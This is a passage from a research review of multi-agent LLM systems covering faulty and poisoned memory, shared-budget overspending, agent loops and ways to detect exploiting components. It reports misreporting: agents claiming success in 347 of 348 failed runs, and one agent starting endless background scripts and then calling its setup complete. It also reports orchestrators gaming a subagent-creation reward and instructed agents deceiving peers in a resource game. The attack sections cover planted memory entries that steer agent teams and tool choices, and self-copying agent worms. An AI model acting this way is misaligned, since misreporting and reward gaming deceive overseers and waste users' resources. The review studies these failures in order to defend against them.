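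*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) models why lenient judging matters. Suppose an agent makes errors on 20% of tasks when its memory is clean, and this rate rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point of wrong entries in memory. Suppose also that the judge accepts 90% of correct results. With these invented figures, about 24% of memory entries end up wrong if the judge accepts 60% of wrong results, and about 3% if it accepts only 10% of them.

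Many agents also turn records of past runs into general rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that a faulty rule can return after it is deleted. The rule shapes how an agent acts, the system stores a record of the run, and the agent later infers the same rule from that record. They compared agents that stored such rules with agents that wrote new guidance for each task and then discarded it. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance, 26.7% when it stored it, and 29.3% without any memory. The success rate of a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, fell only from 96.0% to 92.7% when it stored guidance. The comparison shows that storing rules did harm in these tests, but the evidence that faulty rules reproduce is weaker, since it consists of associations between earlier and later rules.

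A correct entry can also become wrong when the world changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents use simple calendar, task and mail services, then silently changed one detail, such as which end of a priority scale was highest. When the documentation did not explain the detail, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks. Experience with the current version raised this to 100%, and experience with the old version lowered it to 23%. In a set of tests with fuller documentation, more practice lowered success after a change, from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

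The agents also rarely noticed these failures. With complete documentation, they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. Xu and colleagues did not test what happens if agents keep writing such runs back to memory, but a system that trusts its agents' reports would store nearly all of these failures as successes.

Despite these findings, memory can improve an agent's overall performance. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, found that a memory of short lessons raised an agent's average score across eight test sets from 79.5 to 87.0. They also examined 355 failures, across five memory methods, on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model traced 52% of these failures to an entry the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. But some failures would probably have happened anyway. When the researchers reran the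 agent without memory, it failed on 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before, compared with 6.5% when it had the short lessons.

### When a memory grows too large

A large memory can harm an agent's performance even if most of its entries were correct when the agent wrote them. *Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar et al., 2026) describes a memory for long conversations that grew to 675 entries, of which the system retrieved five at a time. Accuracy fell from about 70% to 58% as conversations passed 100 turns. Between 5.9% and 6.7% of attempts in the paper's experiments repeated an approach that had already failed.

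Their remedy periodically groups recent failures, writes a short rule for each group and deletes the original records. Rules lose weight over time unless new experience supports them. The method raised accuracy on questions about long conversations by 7.6 percentage points, to 72.8%, with about 472 memory entries. They also report a 9.1-point gain on software problems, but that experiment was a simulation.

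On one conversation with many difficult questions, the method deleted 43% of the memory and scored 19.5 points lower than the system without deletion. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to their assumption that a memory involved in a failure must have caused it.

Size alone may not matter much in smaller memories. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tested three methods for filtering out unhelpful or repetitive records in memories that held only hundreds of records. The methods made no meaningful difference, with accuracy on household tasks moving from 40.0% to 40.4%.

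*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that rewriting stored lessons can make them worse. Many systems have a language model do this after every task, on the assumption that it does no harm. The paper recommends keeping records of events separate from the lessons drawn from them. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) adds that a system can lose knowledge when developers replace the model that maintains its memory or move the memory elsewhere.

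### Entries that someone plants on purpose

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) tested whether one member of a team could mislead the others through their shared memory. Three agents debated multiple-choice questions, and the system stored the debate whenever the team answered correctly. One malicious agent helped answer earlier questions correctly, but added a false statement relevant to a later one. The table gives the team's accuracy on that later question with GPT-5.4-nano.

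| Condition | Reasoning | Common misconceptions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| False claim in the final debate only | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| Planted record only | 63% | 32% | 31% |
| Both | 52% | 16% | 12% |

The agents usually rejected the claim when a teammate made it directly, but often accepted it when it appeared in a stored debate that had ended in a correct answer. This is another credit assignment problem, because the correct answer counts in favour of every statement in the debate, including those that did not contribute to it.

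A more structured memory, which selects and summarises past debates, offered some protection. It retrieved planted records in 51% to 58% of cases, compared with 87% to 100% for the basic memory. Accuracy under the full attack was 63%, 49% and 41% on the three sets of questions. An auditing agent that reviewed the debates also helped, but least in medicine, where false claims were hard to check and the attack's success rate fell only from 79.1% to 67.2%. The attacker knew in advance what question would be asked, which would be unusual outside an experiment.

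Planted entries can also change which tool an agent uses. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added three misleading records to a memory of 300 genuine ones and gave agents a choice between a safe tool and a risky one. Across ten models and three sets of tasks, the agents chose the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of cases. The attack still succeeded 43.1% of the time when the memory had grown to 2,000 genuine records and the planted ones made up about 0.15% of it. A few harmful entries can therefore do damage even in a large memory if the system retrieves them when the agent is making a relevant decision.

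Zhang and colleagues compared three defences in a setting where the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time. A filter for unnatural text lowered the success rate to 65.8%, a trained classifier to 69.8%, and a language model that looked for suspicious entries to 54.9%. The planted records read like ordinary experience, which made them hard to identify from their text alone.

The harmful entries in these two experiments did not need to copy themselves. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied harmful text that does copy itself. They tested three agent programs, which they leave unnamed while the developers work on fixes. An agent that read the text saved it to a file, later loaded the file, and passed the text to another agent in a shared channel. Starting from one message, the text reached three agents in a row without any human action, including in one chain that crossed between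 different programs. In terms of the growth rule, each agent in the chain produced at least one new copy, but the tests did not measure how many copies an average agent would produce in a large network.

Removing permissions helped only partly. In one program, disabling messaging stopped the text from spreading but left it in the first agent's files, while disabling file writing stopped it from persisting but still let it spread. Disabling both stopped the attack but also the agent's normal work.

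Zha and Wang's defence tracks where text came from. It labels outside text, and anything an agent writes after reading such text, as untrusted. It then blocks untrusted files from being loaded into a model that can still take risky actions, such as messaging other agents. It also locks important configuration files and accepts new memories only in a fixed format. The defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated on the one program where they tried it, and they report that ordinary work continued. However, agents can no longer share free-form summaries as trusted memories, and such summaries make up much of what agents usually share.

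### Remedies and the sharing they give up

Recording where each memory entry came from lets an agent check the entry before following it. Lee and colleagues linked every lesson to the run it came from and told the agent to consult that run when a lesson was unclear, conflicted with another or came from a failure. Failures on tasks the agent had usually solved without memory fell from 6.5% to 4.5%, and the average score rose from 87.0 to 90.2.

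Keeping the sources takes space. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a model that repeatedly summarised its own memory could correct planted errors as long as the original material fitted within a fixed size limit. After eight rounds the material no longer fitted, and the model corrected none of the errors. A label without the source may achieve little, since Chen and colleagues found that labelling records with their origin made no difference unless the label was related to whether the records were true.

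A system can also check an entry against its source before storing it. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) does this because a false entry can be just as relevant, new and recent as a true one. Checking an entry against existing records instead can preserve errors. When Chen and colleagues admitted only answers that agreed with the majority of records, the rule kept corrections out of memories that were already mostly false, and those memories became 99.3% false.

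Expiry takes less work, but it can remove the wrong entries. Deleting rarely retrieved entries cut the memory of Xiong and colleagues' health-records agent from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering its accuracy. But this rule would keep a misleading entry that the system retrieves often. Deleting entries regardless of use would remove that entry, but it would remove accurate entries too. In the invented example, raising weekly deletion from 10% to 40% stops the misleading lesson from growing, but after ten weeks only about three of the 95 accurate entries remain.

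Scoring entries by the outcomes of tasks that use them measures usefulness more directly, but takes time. Suppose tasks normally succeed 80% of the time, but only 60% of the time with a misleading lesson. The system needs about 24 uses of the lesson for this difference to reach two standard errors. If it retrieves the entry twice a week, that takes 12 weeks, and by then the lesson could have filled much of the memory. If the system recorded which entries derive from which, it could combine the results of all the copies. Starting with five copies, each retrieved twice a week, it would have enough uses in just over two weeks. It could also delete the copies along with the original.

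Even then, the system has to determine which entry contributed to a success or failure. *MemDoctor* (2026) found that a model may well attribute an error to its own reasoning when the error came from memory. *MEMOIR* (2026) estimates an entry's contribution from the share of its words that reappear in the answer. Taken alone, this measures copying, so an entry that the model copied into a wrong answer would also score well. *MEMOIR* also notes that entries the system already retrieves get more chances to earn credit, and it gives rarely used entries a bonus to offset this. The bonus may help the system find a useful entry it has overlooked, but each trial of a bad entry puts a task at risk.

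Separate memories prevent an error from spreading between agents, but then every agent has to discover the same facts for itself. A compromise is to share a memory for only one task. Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Share* with teams of agents that worked on the same task in parallel. They trained a small model to decide which findings to share, giving it a bonus when another agent used a finding and the task earned some reward. The teams finished much sooner than teams without a shared memory, and their answers were as good or better. Sharing every finding did not bring similar gains. Because the memory disappears after each task, neither mistakes nor useful discoveries carry over to the next one.

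Stricter retrieval has a similar drawback. *PersistBench* (2026) tested a rule that retrieved personal memories only if they were similar enough to the request. At the strictest setting, the rate at which memories from one area of a user's life wrongly affected answers about another fell from 50% to 0%. But the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

Checking the results of actions works better. When Xu and colleagues told agents to read back what they had changed and correct any mismatch, the success rate with outdated experience rose from 46% to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to 69% without it. However, these agents made two to three times as many model calls as agents with up-to-date experience. Developers who can run only a limited number of checks should probably run them early. In Chen and colleagues' first 15 runs per condition, 47%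 of memories ended mostly false without verified records. A fixed number of verified records reduced this to 20% when added at the start, 33% when spread evenly, and 40% when added at the end.

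## Overspending from a common budget

A memory entry takes up context space every time an agent reads it, but that space isn't counted against the agent that wrote it. The same problem arises whenever components draw tokens, money or tool calls from a common budget, because each component's spending leaves less for all of them, not just for itself.

### Why shared costs lead to overspending

Suppose ten agents share all costs equally. One of them can make another batch of search calls, which is worth 2 to its own score and costs the system 5. The agent's share of the cost is only 0.5, so it gains 1.5 by making the calls. The other nine agents lose 4.5 between them, which leaves the system 3 worse off. If all ten agents do the same, each gains 2, pays 5 and ends up 3 worse off than if none had made the extra calls.

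In general, let *v* be the value of some spending to the agent, *c* its full cost and *n* the number of agents. The agent gains by spending, and the system loses, whenever

*c*/*n* < *v* < *c*.

When ten agents equally share a batch's cost of 5, an agent gains by running the batch if it is worth more than 0.5 to that agent, even if it is worth less than 5. With 50 agents, the threshold falls to 0.1. An agent that works alone bears the full cost, so it has no incentive to run a batch worth less than 5.

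The example is fairly mild because it assumes that whatever raises the agent's score also helps the user. If the agent earns its score from something useless, the system loses the full 5. An agent that has no information about costs would also spend for any positive *v*.

When the budget is fixed, like the shared search calls in the battery-recycling example, a component that uses too much of it leaves other components unable to do some of their work.

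### Agents that take more than their share

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much damage one greedy agent can do in GovSim, a simulation in which four language-model agents discuss how much of a shared resource to take and then act. The resource, such as a stock of fish, lasts indefinitely if the agents don't take too much. One agent followed a plan for uncooperative behaviour, which the system revised after every turn. The plans included taking too much while sounding polite, making false promises, threatening the others, and grabbing resources early for fear of a shortage.

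Each simulation ran for up to 12 rounds. The results with an uncooperative agent are averages over the different kinds of behaviour.

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Units per agent, all cooperative | Units per agent, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 120.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 120.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 58.0 | 32.5 |
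| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 51.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 62.3 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The paper's headline claim that cooperative agents sustained the resource in every run holds only for the two GPT models. The other four models sometimes or always exhausted it, even with no uncooperative agent present.

The reported inequality gives a rough upper limit on how much the uncooperative agent collected, which the averages don't show. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average was 47.7 units and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was 0.3. One agent could therefore have collected at most about 105 units, leaving about 29 for each of the others. Even 105 is less than the 120 units it would have collected if everyone had cooperated.

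Whether such an agent survives selection therefore depends on what the developer compares. A developer who compares whole teams would remove the greedy agent, but one who ranks the four agents by what each collects would keep it, and it would then meet the test for an exploiting component.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way, because the researchers told one to do so. The public goods games described earlier are better evidence. Unlike fish, tokens also don't grow back, so a greedy agent in a real system takes from a fixed amount and can't destroy future growth.

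### Orchestrators that create too many subagents

An orchestrator can overspend by creating subagents that it doesn't need. Moonshot's Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, gives the formula for the reward with two temporary bonuses mentioned earlier:

*r* = λ₁ × *r*<sub>parallel</sub> + λ₂ × *r*<sub>finish</sub> + *r*<sub>perf</sub>.

The last term measures performance on the task. The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, whether or not they save time, to keep it from settling into using a single agent for all the work. The orchestrator can therefore raise its reward by creating many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully, which the team calls "spurious parallelism". This is exploitation while the bonus lasts, because the reward rises even though the extra subagents only use more resources.

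The middle term counters this by rewarding subtasks that subagents finish. An orchestrator could still gain by assigning trivial subtasks, but only until the weights λ₁ and λ₂ reach zero.

The team also limits each run by its critical steps, a measure of how long the run takes. Each stage counts as the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three subagents take 4, 6 and 10, the stage counts as 11. Adding 20 more subagents that take 10 steps each leaves the count at 11, although the total rises from 21 to 221. The limit removes any benefit from useless subagents, but it doesn't count their tokens. Those tokens could become expensive in long runs, which can reach 1,500 steps according to Zhang's survey of orchestration traces.

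Without such a reward, needless subagents are only waste, as in Anthropic's early research system. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the system's agents also distracted each other with too many updates and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. It responded by adding rules to the prompts. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents.

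However, spending more was often worthwhile. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On the company's internal research tests, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. But on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use by itself explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the team's advantage may therefore have come from its larger budget.

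Comparisons with equal budgets support this, at least for some tasks. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning, and the single agents did as well or better on questions that require connecting several facts.

The result of such a comparison depends on which tokens it counts. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. The study excludes tokens read from its budget because repeated prompts would otherwise use most of a team's budget. This makes sense for comparing how well agents use their reasoning, but the user still pays for the repeated prompts. The paper also notes that Kim and colleagues matched average reasoning tokens, although their single agents took 7.2 turns on average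 and their centrally coordinated teams took 27.7.

Teams of agents don't always use more tokens than single agents. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as team runs, mostly because the single-agent runs included the most demanding type of task.

More recent orchestrators still vary greatly in how well they use subagents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) tested ten models on eight kinds of task. Higher spending generally went with better results in mathematics and file downloading, but not reliably in the other five kinds of task for which the paper describes this relationship, including web research and long-form writing. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate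 number. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer tasks themselves, so the benchmark doesn't show when they should have created no subagents.

### Agents that keep each other busy

Two agents can also use up a budget by replying to each other indefinitely. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to cause this in February 2026 with agents that ran continuously and could use a chat server, email and a command line. A person who did not own the agents made four attempts:

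1. Asked to watch its files until nothing changed, an agent waited about three minutes and stopped.
2. Asked to keep updating a file while checking whether it was out of date, the agent started two background scripts that would run forever, then reported that the setup was complete.
3. Asked to compare notes, two agents talked for about six minutes. One mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but eventually worked this out and ended the conversation.
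4. Told to answer each other's messages with a thought and another question, the two agents kept going and began designing a system for coordinating agents.

The original text of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the last attempt lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, but the revised online version reports that the agents ended the exchange themselves after about an hour. Either way, the conversation was cheap, since 60,000 tokens cost 90 cents even at $15 per million. The scripts could cost more in the long run because nobody had arranged for them to stop.

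Loops can become much more expensive when an agent rereads a growing conversation. If each pass adds *m* tokens and the model rereads everything each time, it reads *m* × *k*(*k* + 1)/2 tokens over *k* passes. With 1,000 tokens per pass, 10 passes take 55,000 tokens and 100 passes take about 5 million. At $3 per million tokens, the cost rises from 17 cents to about $15, unless the provider charges less for cached text.

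*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit. It confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, fewer than 1% of those searched. The true share is probably higher, because the search excluded agents that fail to make progress for reasons not visible in the code. In one project, the program kept calling the model as long as the model requested web searches, and added each request to the conversation.

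Popular agent frameworks let developers limit the number of turns, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave these limits out, set them badly, or put them where they don't cover the whole loop. For example, a limit of 20 turns per agent won't stop two agents from passing a task back and forth if the count restarts with every handover.

Most such loops are waste rather than exploitation. They would become exploitation if the system chose which agents to keep by how many messages they answered, because each agent would then raise the other's rating. The model provider earns money from the extra tokens, as it does from any wasted tokens. If that income alone counted as an outside owner's gain, all waste would be exploitation, so it makes sense to count it only when the owner helped cause the extra use.

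### How much each extra agent adds

Even a team that stops on time may have more agents than it needs. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measures how much variety extra agents add to a team's answers. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pull less hard on average in larger groups. The lazy reasoning agent described earlier also makes less effort, but this study is about repeated answers and doesn't show agents making less effort.

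The calculation starts with a standard correction from survey statistics. If *N* agents give answers with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. If ρ is 0, ten agents count as ten. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 1.8, and if ρ is 1 they count as one. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that the correlation changes with team size as ρ = *cN*<sup>−β</sup>, which gives their scaling law for the value of each agent:

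*R*(*N*) = *N*<sub>eff</sub>/*N* = 1 / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*<sup>−β</sup>).

The constant *c* sets the level of correlation, and β sets how quickly it falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation never falls, and the team can never be worth more than 1/*c* independent agents. If β is between 0 and 1, the team's value keeps growing, roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>β</sup>. With a β of 0.25, a large team must grow to 16 times its size to double its value. If β is 1 or more, the value grows in proportion to the number of agents.

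The table applies the law to copies of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical word problems. It uses the values fitted for debate, where every agent reads every other agent's answer, and for self-correction, where each agent rereads only its own.

| Agents | Worth when debating | Worth when self-correcting | Answers read per debate round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 90 |
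| 30 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 870 |

Going from 5 to 30 debaters multiplies the amount of text they read by more than 40 but adds the equivalent of about 0.3 independent agents. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, a debating team could be worth at most about 1.2 independent agents. This was mainly because copies of the same model already agreed strongly before they exchanged any answers, and less because of the debate itself.

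Accuracy is a better guide than variety of answers to whether to add agents, because variety is useful only if some of the answers are better, and a team whose agents all answer correctly has none. On the word problems, a single agent solved about 10%, while teams solved 26% to 28% whether they debated or corrected themselves. Debate used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective agent as self-correction, with no significant gain in accuracy.

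Bertalanič and Fortuna recommend three to five self-correcting agents when one agent solves more than half of the tasks, and about ten for harder tasks. Developers can also fit the law to teams of two, three and five agents, then use it to predict the value of larger teams. Across three model families, these predictions were off by 5% to 12% on average.

Mixing three model families raised the ceiling on the word problems from 1.8 to about 2.9 independent agents. β stayed near zero, so there was still a ceiling, though the abstract describes the result as escaping it.

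The extra copies in these experiments are waste rather than exploitation, because no signal favours them. But if a system kept agents because they often agreed with the team's final answer, redundant copies would score very well and could meet the test for exploitation.

### Fixed caps and budget allocators

The simplest remedy is to give each component its own cap. In *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026), an agent's cap covers both its own spending and that of any agents it creates. The system checks before a run that no agent has allocated more than it has. An orchestrator with 60,000 tokens could still create 50 subagents, but they would have at most 1,200 tokens each on average.

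With separate caps, the whole batch of calls in the opening example would come out of the agent's own allowance. The agent would refuse to spend 5 for a gain of 2 if it could use the 5 for something better or keep it, as agents in Hayek could keep their money. But if it loses any unspent allowance, it may as well make the calls. Equal caps can leave one component short while another has more than it can use.

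Budget allocators try to give each component a more suitable amount. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, describe one that divides money among the phases of a task before work begins. It receives the task, a description of the phases and the total budget. A language model then estimates how many tokens each phase needs to reach about 50% and 90% of its potential, and how much the phase can contribute at most. From these estimates, ZEBRA draws a curve for each phase,

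*f*(*x*) = *a* × (1 − *e*<sup>−*bx*</sup>),

where *x* is the money spent, *a* is the most the phase can contribute and *b* is how quickly it gets there. An ordinary algorithm divides the budget so that the last cent adds the same amount in every phase that receives money. A phase gets nothing if even its first cent would do more good elsewhere. This version adds the phases' contributions together. Another multiplies them, which suits tasks where one weak phase can spoil the result.

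Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested ZEBRA on 150 programming tasks, each with four phases: planning, dividing up the problem, writing code and revising it. The table shows how much of the unlimited system's average score each method kept with half its usual spending. The figures for the two fixed caps were calculated from the reported score differences.

| Method of dividing the budget | Score kept |
|---|---|
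| Equal caps | about 85% |
| A language model chooses directly | 88.1% |
| ZEBRA, adding contributions | 92.0% |
| Fixed caps based on past spending | about 93% |
| ZEBRA, multiplying contributions | 94.4% |

ZEBRA clearly beat equal caps, but its lead over caps based on past spending was small. Setting those caps requires earlier runs of the same system, which ZEBRA does not need. However, ZEBRA's estimates used about another third of the budget, which the table leaves out. When the estimates came out of the same budget, ZEBRA still beat the language model's direct choice at 80% of usual spending, but its advantage was no longer significant at half of usual spending on a question-answering task. For a system that runs the same kind of task every day, caps based on past spending look like the better choice. Equal caps may be enough, since they did as well as ZEBRA on the question-answering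 task, where all three phases mattered about equally.

Context space needs a different kind of allocator, one that chooses what each agent should read. *RCR-Router* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains an allocator that uses an agent's role, the stage of the task, and the agent's recent token use, delays and results to decide whether to give it 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens of shared memory. The allocator then fills that space with the entries that seem most relevant for their length. The training reward is the quality of the result minus penalties for tokens and time.

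The router cut token use by 35% and running time by 38% on average across three benchmarks, compared with showing every agent the whole memory. It used only 6% to 17% fewer tokens than fixed rules about what each role should see. It also did better on the tasks than the fixed rules, raising success on simulated household tasks from 62.2% to 67.3%.

### How a component could inflate its needs

An allocator creates a new selection signal because it gives more to components that appear to need more. Suppose ZEBRA's additive version has 6 cents to divide between searching and checking. The true values are *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1/cent for searching, and *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3/cent for checking. The table shows what happens if searching misleads the allocator.

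| Claim about searching | Searching gets | Checking gets | True total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.9 cents | 4.1 cents | 1.06 |
| Needs three times the tokens | 2.1 cents | 3.9 cents | 1.06 |
| Worth twice as much | 2.4 cents | 3.6 cents | 1.05 |
| Both | 3.2 cents | 2.8 cents | 0.99 |

The search phase gains little by overstating only its needs. If it reported needing six times as many tokens, its share would fall to 1.3 cents, because each cent would seem to achieve too little. It gains more by overstating its value, and most by overstating both. It would then meet the test for exploitation if its developers kept it because of the size of its budget or because of results that a bigger budget made possible.

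A phase in ZEBRA can't make these claims itself, because a separate model makes the estimates. But that model works from descriptions, and the experiments on tool selection showed that praise in a description can influence which tool a model chooses. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested ZEBRA with random errors in its estimates. Errors of around 50% lowered the score by only 1.4 points when independent, but removed ZEBRA's advantage over direct choice when correlated. They did not test a component that always exaggerates in its own favour.

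Caps based on past spending are easier to manipulate, because a component that spends more this month gets a larger cap next month. RCR-Router could have a similar weakness, since it takes recent token use into account. Its token penalty discourages generous budgets during training, but an agent that changed its behaviour afterwards could still exploit whatever pattern the router had learned.

It is also hard to tell exaggeration from honest error. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* cites evidence that token use can vary by a factor of 30 between runs of the same task. Leading models' predictions of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and were usually too low. A component that asks for three times what it needs would therefore not stand out in a single run. An allocator could test for exaggeration by giving the component less on a random sample of tasks and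 measuring whether the final results get worse, although some of those tasks might fail as a result.

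## How exploiting components are detected

The most direct test for exploitation is to remove the component. A developer runs similar tasks with and without it and compares success rates and total costs. In the earlier example of a search component that supplied extra citations, removing it would raise the score from $5.40 to $6.00 per task. Giving a component fewer resources on a random sample of tasks is a milder form of this test.

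This comparison is fair only if the rest of the system can work without the component. If an orchestrator still waits for a reply from a checker that no longer exists, the run may fail for that reason alone, and the checker will look more valuable than it is. The developer should therefore change the orchestrator's instructions as well. Hiding a component's text from the model, as in attention suppression, takes less computation, but it measures the component's influence rather than its benefit.

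### Restarting a run partway through

Rerunning whole tasks takes a lot of compute, so a developer may prefer to save a run partway through and restart it with the component's output removed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that this method can be unreliable because restored copies may not reproduce the original run. They saved 24 states in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, and used a fixed plan of actions instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

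A sequence of random numbers determined which tool calls failed, but the saved states did not include the program's position in that sequence. Saving this position removed all the differences. The final task results were the same in every case, so comparing only those would not have revealed the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether such differences would change what a language model does.

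A developer can allow for this by restarting an unedited copy several times to see how much the results differ by chance, as Zhang's survey of credit assignment also recommends. Removing a component's text doesn't undo what the component has already done. If a worker has overwritten a file, for example, the restart has to begin before the worker acted.

### Backups and the Shapley value

Single removals undervalue backups, as earlier examples showed. If either of two components is enough for a result worth 1, each has a marginal contribution of 0 but a Shapley value of one half. Yang and colleagues give the standard formula for the Shapley value:

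φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *n* is the number of components, *v*(*S*) is the score with only the components in set *S*, and the sum covers every *S* that excludes *i*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the components in *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the score of *S*. For each of the two backups, the formula gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

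Now add a third component that lowers the value of any result from 1 to 0.8.

| Component | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| First backup | 0 | 0.47 |
| Second backup | 0 | 0.47 |
| Harmful component | −0.20 | −0.13 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.8, the system's actual score. The harmful component's Shapley value understates the damage that component does, because the component comes first in a third of the orders, when there is no result to spoil. Marginal contribution is therefore the better guide for deciding whether to remove one component from the current system. The Shapley value is more useful for showing that a component with no marginal contribution may be a backup.

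Removing one component at a time can also fail to identify harmful components. If two memory entries contain the same misleading lesson, deleting either one leaves the other in place, so both look harmless.

An exact calculation for ten components takes 102,400 runs, with 100 tasks for each of the 1,024 combinations. Testing only the full system and each single removal takes 1,100. A common approximation adds the components one at a time in many random orders and averages what each component adds. In the example with two backups, a component's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 across orders, so 100 random orders would give a standard error of 0.05.

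For ten components, testing 100 orders takes up to 1,000 scores, barely fewer than the 1,024 needed for an exact calculation. For 20 components, 100 orders take up to 2,000 scores, while the exact calculation takes more than a million. Developers can reduce the number further by stopping an order once the score is close to the full system's, or by grouping components that do the same job and treating them as one. They could also just remove each pair of components in turn, which takes 45 tests for ten components and is enough to reveal simple backups.

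### Detecting extra cost

Every run already produces a cost record, so looking for unexplained costs takes fewer special experiments. Suppose a component adds 18.6% to the cost of a run, roughly the relative size of one diverted task in the *LeechHijack* experiment. Suppose also that the cost of honest runs has a standard deviation of 40% of the mean. The extra cost is then less than half a standard deviation. If costs are normally distributed, about a third of honest runs cost at least that much more than average, so the cost of a single run is not enough to detect the component.

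The average of *n* independent runs has a standard error of 40%/√*n*. For the extra cost to equal three standard errors,

*n* = (3 × 40 / 18.6)² ≈ 41.6,

or 42 runs. Even then, the measured average has only about an even chance of passing the threshold, because it may fall slightly above or below its expected value. Raising the chance to 90% takes about 85 runs.

This calculation assumes that the developer knows exactly what runs cost without exploitation. If not, the developer has to measure that too, which takes about 84 runs with the component and 84 without it. A baseline recorded after the component was added would already include the extra cost. The calculation also assumes the same mix of tasks throughout, since a month of harder tasks would raise costs without any exploitation. If a few runs cost many times the average, as sometimes happens with agents, 42 runs may be too few for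 the normal approximation.

Running the same tasks with and without the component makes exploitation easier to detect if most of the variation in cost comes from the tasks. If the costs of two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.75, 21 pairs are enough to reach three standard errors. That is 42 runs in total, compared with 168 without pairing. Occasional exploitation is much harder to detect. A component that adds 18.6% to the cost of only one run in ten adds 1.86% on average, which takes about 4,200 runs to detect against a known baseline.

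A threshold of two standard errors would need fewer runs but produce more false alarms. A developer who checks 100 honest components every week would expect about 118 false alarms a year at two standard errors and about 7 at three. A real alarm shows only that a component uses a lot of resources. The developer still needs a removal test to find out whether the component's benefit justifies that use.

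### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a run to fail and at which step. The usual definition of the cause is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and step. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 from a hand-built team. When the benchmark came out, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

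Step-level results have improved since then. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to rank the steps of a failed run, using a language model's internal activations as the model reads each step. It was also tested on *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark of 12,326 failures. Each failure was made by replaying the first part of a successful run and then inserting an error, so it is known which step contained the error. The table gives the share of runs in which each method picked the labelled step.

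| Method | Who&When, algorithm-built | Who&When, hand-built | Who&When Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first step | 16.13% | 1.72% | 7.35% |
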